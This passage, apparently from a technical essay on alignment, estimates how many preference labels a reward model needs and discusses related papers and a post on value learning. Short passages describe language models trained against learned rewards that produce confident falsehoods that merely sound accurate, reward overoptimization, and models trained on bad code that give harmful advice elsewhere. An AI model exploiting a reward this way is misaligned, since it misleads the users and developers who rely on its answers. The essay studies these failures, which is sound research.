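| 1,000 weights to 0.01, differences of length 1 | 6,644 | 40 million |
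| 1,000 weights to 0.1, differences of length 1 | 3,322 | 396,000 |
| 10 weights to 0.01, differences of length 1 | 67 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 weights to 0.01, differences of length 31.6 | 6,644 | 40,000 |

The required precision affects the discrepancy much more than the number of weights does. Accepting a standard deviation of 0.1 halves the number of bits but reduces the Bradley–Terry minimum by a factor of 100, while cutting the number of weights from 1,000 to 10 reduces both minimums by a factor of 100.

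The length of the attribute differences matters just as much. A length of 31.6 means the two responses differ by a full unit on all 1,000 attributes, so each label can add up to 250 to the total precision instead of 1/4. But the developer would have to find pairs whose differences nearly cancel out, because otherwise one response would almost always win. The minimum of 40,000 is therefore optimistic.

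The remaining assumption is the shape of the choice curve. If annotators made mistakes 10% of the time regardless of how close the responses were, each well-chosen label would carry 0.53 bits, and the minimum would be about 12,500 labels.

Few uses of a reward model need weights this precise. When the attribute difference between two responses has length one, weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 each predict the chance of winning to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure the error in the predicted gaps rather than in each weight. They show that for d weights and n labels, the typical error across the compared pairs shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), apart from a constant and a term for the confidence level.

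For near-ties, the Fisher information formula gives a best attainable error of about 2√(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels. With 1,000 weights and 25,000 labels, the error is 0.4, which would be small enough to order most pairs with a gap of 1 or more correctly. A developer could therefore have a useful reward model long before knowing all the weights.

### Attributes that never vary

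In the original bread dough example, both answers were accurate, so the annotator's choice gives no information about how much they value accuracy. If every pair in the dataset is like this, the entry for accuracy in x is always zero, and so are its row and column in the information matrix. The weight for accuracy then still has a standard deviation of 1 after any number of labels, including 40 million.

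The labels could provide 6,637 of the 6,644 bits the developer wanted, or 99.9%, and still contain no information about accuracy. A count of bits would hardly reflect this gap. If the language model later wrote one accurate answer and one inaccurate one, the labels would give the reward model no basis for scoring one above the other.

A test on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem if the pairs came from the same source, since those pairs wouldn't differ in accuracy either. The error that Zhu and colleagues bound can also miss the problem, because it counts mistakes only along the attribute differences that appear in the data. It can be close to zero even when the weight for accuracy is completely wrong.

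Attributes that barely vary cause a milder version of the problem. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the test responses, taking the worst case over all candidates. When the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, connectivity depends on the combination of attributes that varies least in the training pairs. It is zero if that combination never varies in the training pairs but does in the test responses. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

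They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Each dataset had the same ceiling of 10,000 bits, but the accuracies differed by up to eight percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the two lowest accuracies to a mismatch between those datasets, which emphasise safety, and the test, which covers general instructions. Four datasets are too few to establish how much of the difference comes from connectivity. The dataset with the lowest connectivity didn't have the lowest accuracy, and some datasets may also have had noisier labels than others.

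Poor coverage does more harm once a developer uses the scores to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in some cases, always picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many labels the developer collects. This can happen when a response has appeared in very few comparisons and won them by luck. Its estimated score is then very high, so the developer picks it.

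They show that a more cautious method, which lowers the scores of responses that are poorly represented in the data, avoids this loss if the data meet a coverage condition. Penalizing a model for moving too far from the original language model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, is one way to build in such caution. The penalty makes the outcome depend less on how much people value accuracy, though the developer still doesn't learn how much they do.

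### Selecting what a model already represents

In the 1,000-weight example, the developer knows almost nothing about the weights beforehand. A reward model, however, starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want, praise and complain about. The language model may already represent something close to the right concept, in which case the labels only have to select it.

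If a model already represents a million equally likely candidate accounts of human values, picking one takes only about 20 bits. At the 0.36 bits per label implied by the InstructGPT agreement rate, those bits could come from as few as 56 labels. Prior knowledge can also cover attributes that never vary in the comparisons. For example, a model may have learned from other text that people value accuracy. But if what the model learned is wrong, the labels can't correct it.

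A few hundred bits can substantially improve a language model's performance on mathematics problems. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights, but adjusted only 13 numbers, which fixed matrices turned into a change to the whole model. These numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%.

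The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds of training, which produced about 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards. Whatever it retained from them had to fit into 208 bits, plus a few more for the researchers' choice of settings. Adjusting the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%, although worked solutions contain far more bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that much of that extra information is irrelevant detail, whereas a reward depends only on success.

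The gain of 15 percentage points may overstate the effect. The paper also cites another study's score of 88.2% for the untrained model on GSM8K, so some of the gain may come from differences in how the researchers ran the test. But in a separate experiment on harder problems, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the average score on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so training just the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the full improvement.

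Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the necessary knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They note that their findings are limited to mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because their earlier training had included similar problems.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tossed a virtual coin to decide whether to reward each answer, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. They started from a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, that solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After training, four of eight runs scored between 59% and 77.5%.

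Choosing the best of these runs requires only a little information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log2 N bits about the standard used to judge them. For eight runs, the limit is 3 bits, which here could be enough to select a model that solves 77.5% of the problems. They point out that this bound does not limit improvement, since a single bit can distinguish a perfect candidate from a poor one.

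Most of the ability must have come from the model's earlier training. For a version from just before the developers switched to a more specialised data mix, random rewards raised the average score by only 4.3 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. For a much earlier version, even correct rewards added only 0.4 points. The specialised data included school mathematics problems, so the model had probably practised similar ones.

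The gains from random rewards were also unreliable. Across 12 later-stage versions of the model, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to produce correct answers more consistently.

These experiments undermine the premise that a learner has to get everything from the labels. They also suggest a limit to the argument that prior knowledge makes up for the lack of information in the labels, since a few bits are enough only if the model is already close to the target. Neither experiment used human preferences. In mathematics, the researchers could check the final answers against an answer key, which human values lack, so they knew whether training had selected the right behaviour.

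### Concepts that agree on the compared cases

A few labels may select a concept that matches human values on the pairs annotators saw but not on other pairs. Suppose a language model represents both "is accurate" and "sounds accurate". In most pairs of answers about bread dough, the more accurate answer also sounds more accurate, so labels for these pairs fit both concepts equally well.

If the two concepts favour different responses in one pair in a thousand, a label for a random pair carries at most 0.00036 bits about which concept is right, assuming a flip rate of 0.16. The developer would need at least 2,800 labels to get the one bit that separates them. Choosing pairs on which the concepts disagree would take far fewer labels, but the developer has to think of both concepts first, or have a method that finds them.

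That calculation assumes that annotators can recognise the accurate answer. If they can't check the facts, they will tend to choose whichever answer sounds accurate. Labels for the informative pairs will then favour the wrong concept, and collecting more of them will make the learner more confident in it. The labels still carry information about annotators' impressions, but not about what they would choose if they knew the facts.

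Training a language model on the reward makes rare disagreements matter more, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highest. That can include confident falsehoods that rarely appeared in the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues. A concept can therefore predict most labels correctly and still be unsafe to maximise.

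Prior knowledge reduces the number of candidates the labels have to distinguish, but it doesn't remove this problem. If several remaining candidates agree on every compared pair, the choice between them depends on the model's existing tendencies. Those tendencies may favour the concept people intended, but the labels provide no evidence about whether they do.

### The low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few channels. The post claims that if behaviour depended on a thousand separate values, a learner would need an impossible number of examples, but that about ten values might be manageable.

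The calculation behind this claim uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's behaviour:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of attributes, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert's choices matter, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. The post uses an error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 5%. For 100 steps, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 attributes and 120 million for ten, which is nearly 200 times fewer.

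Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, which doesn't rule out learning from far fewer. The post's footnote gives the formula with the words "it suffices that", but the post also calls the demonstrations "necessary" and says that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed". That conclusion would need a lower bound, like the 40 million labels in the 1,000-weight example.

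Most of the 20 billion comes from the error tolerance and the 100-step horizon, which together contribute a factor of a million, rather than from the complexity of values. With a horizon of ten steps, the requirement for 1,000 attributes falls to about 210 million. The formula's result also can't be converted directly into a number of preference labels, because it counts demonstrations, each of which can reveal something about many attributes and carry much more than one bit.

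The post is right that fewer dimensions make learning easier, because under Bradley–Terry the minimum number of labels is proportional to the number of weights. But a learner may not need a bottleneck if it starts with good estimates of most weights, or if only a few of them need to be accurate.

As evidence that values have few dimensions, the post cites research on the insides of language models. In one study, keeping just four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A commenter adds that models trained to write bad code can start giving harmful advice on other subjects, and that one or a few directions in the model's activity often control this behaviour. (A direction here is a particular combination of the model's internal numbers.)

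Another commenter replies that a single direction for goodness doesn't make goodness simple to describe. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number is meaningful only to a model that already knows what elephants are, and the description length of the concept includes that background knowledge.

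The first commenter largely accepts this and suggests that the concept of goodness is stored across the model's weights. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a decent approximation of it must fit within that. This limit is very loose, since 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, or 64,000 times the most that a million labels can carry.

Both the number of directions and the description length can matter, depending on the learner. A model that already represents goodness may need only enough labels to find the right direction, while a model trained from scratch would also have to learn the concept. Low-dimensional activity in a trained model therefore supports the argument that labels can select existing concepts. It doesn't show that human values are simple, or that the selected direction matches them outside the cases tested.

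As a test, the post proposes collecting N comparisons of value-related statements and seeing how well they predict further answers. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should tail off at around 150 comparisons, according to the post.

Under Bradley–Terry, the bend would probably be gradual. With ten weights and 150 labels, the typical error in a predicted gap would still be at least 0.5, or about 13 percentage points near a tie, and halving it would take 600 labels. The result would also depend on which statements the researchers compared and what the learner had already learned. A pretrained model might stop improving early because it had little left to learn from those comparisons, even if the values behind them took billions of bits to describe.
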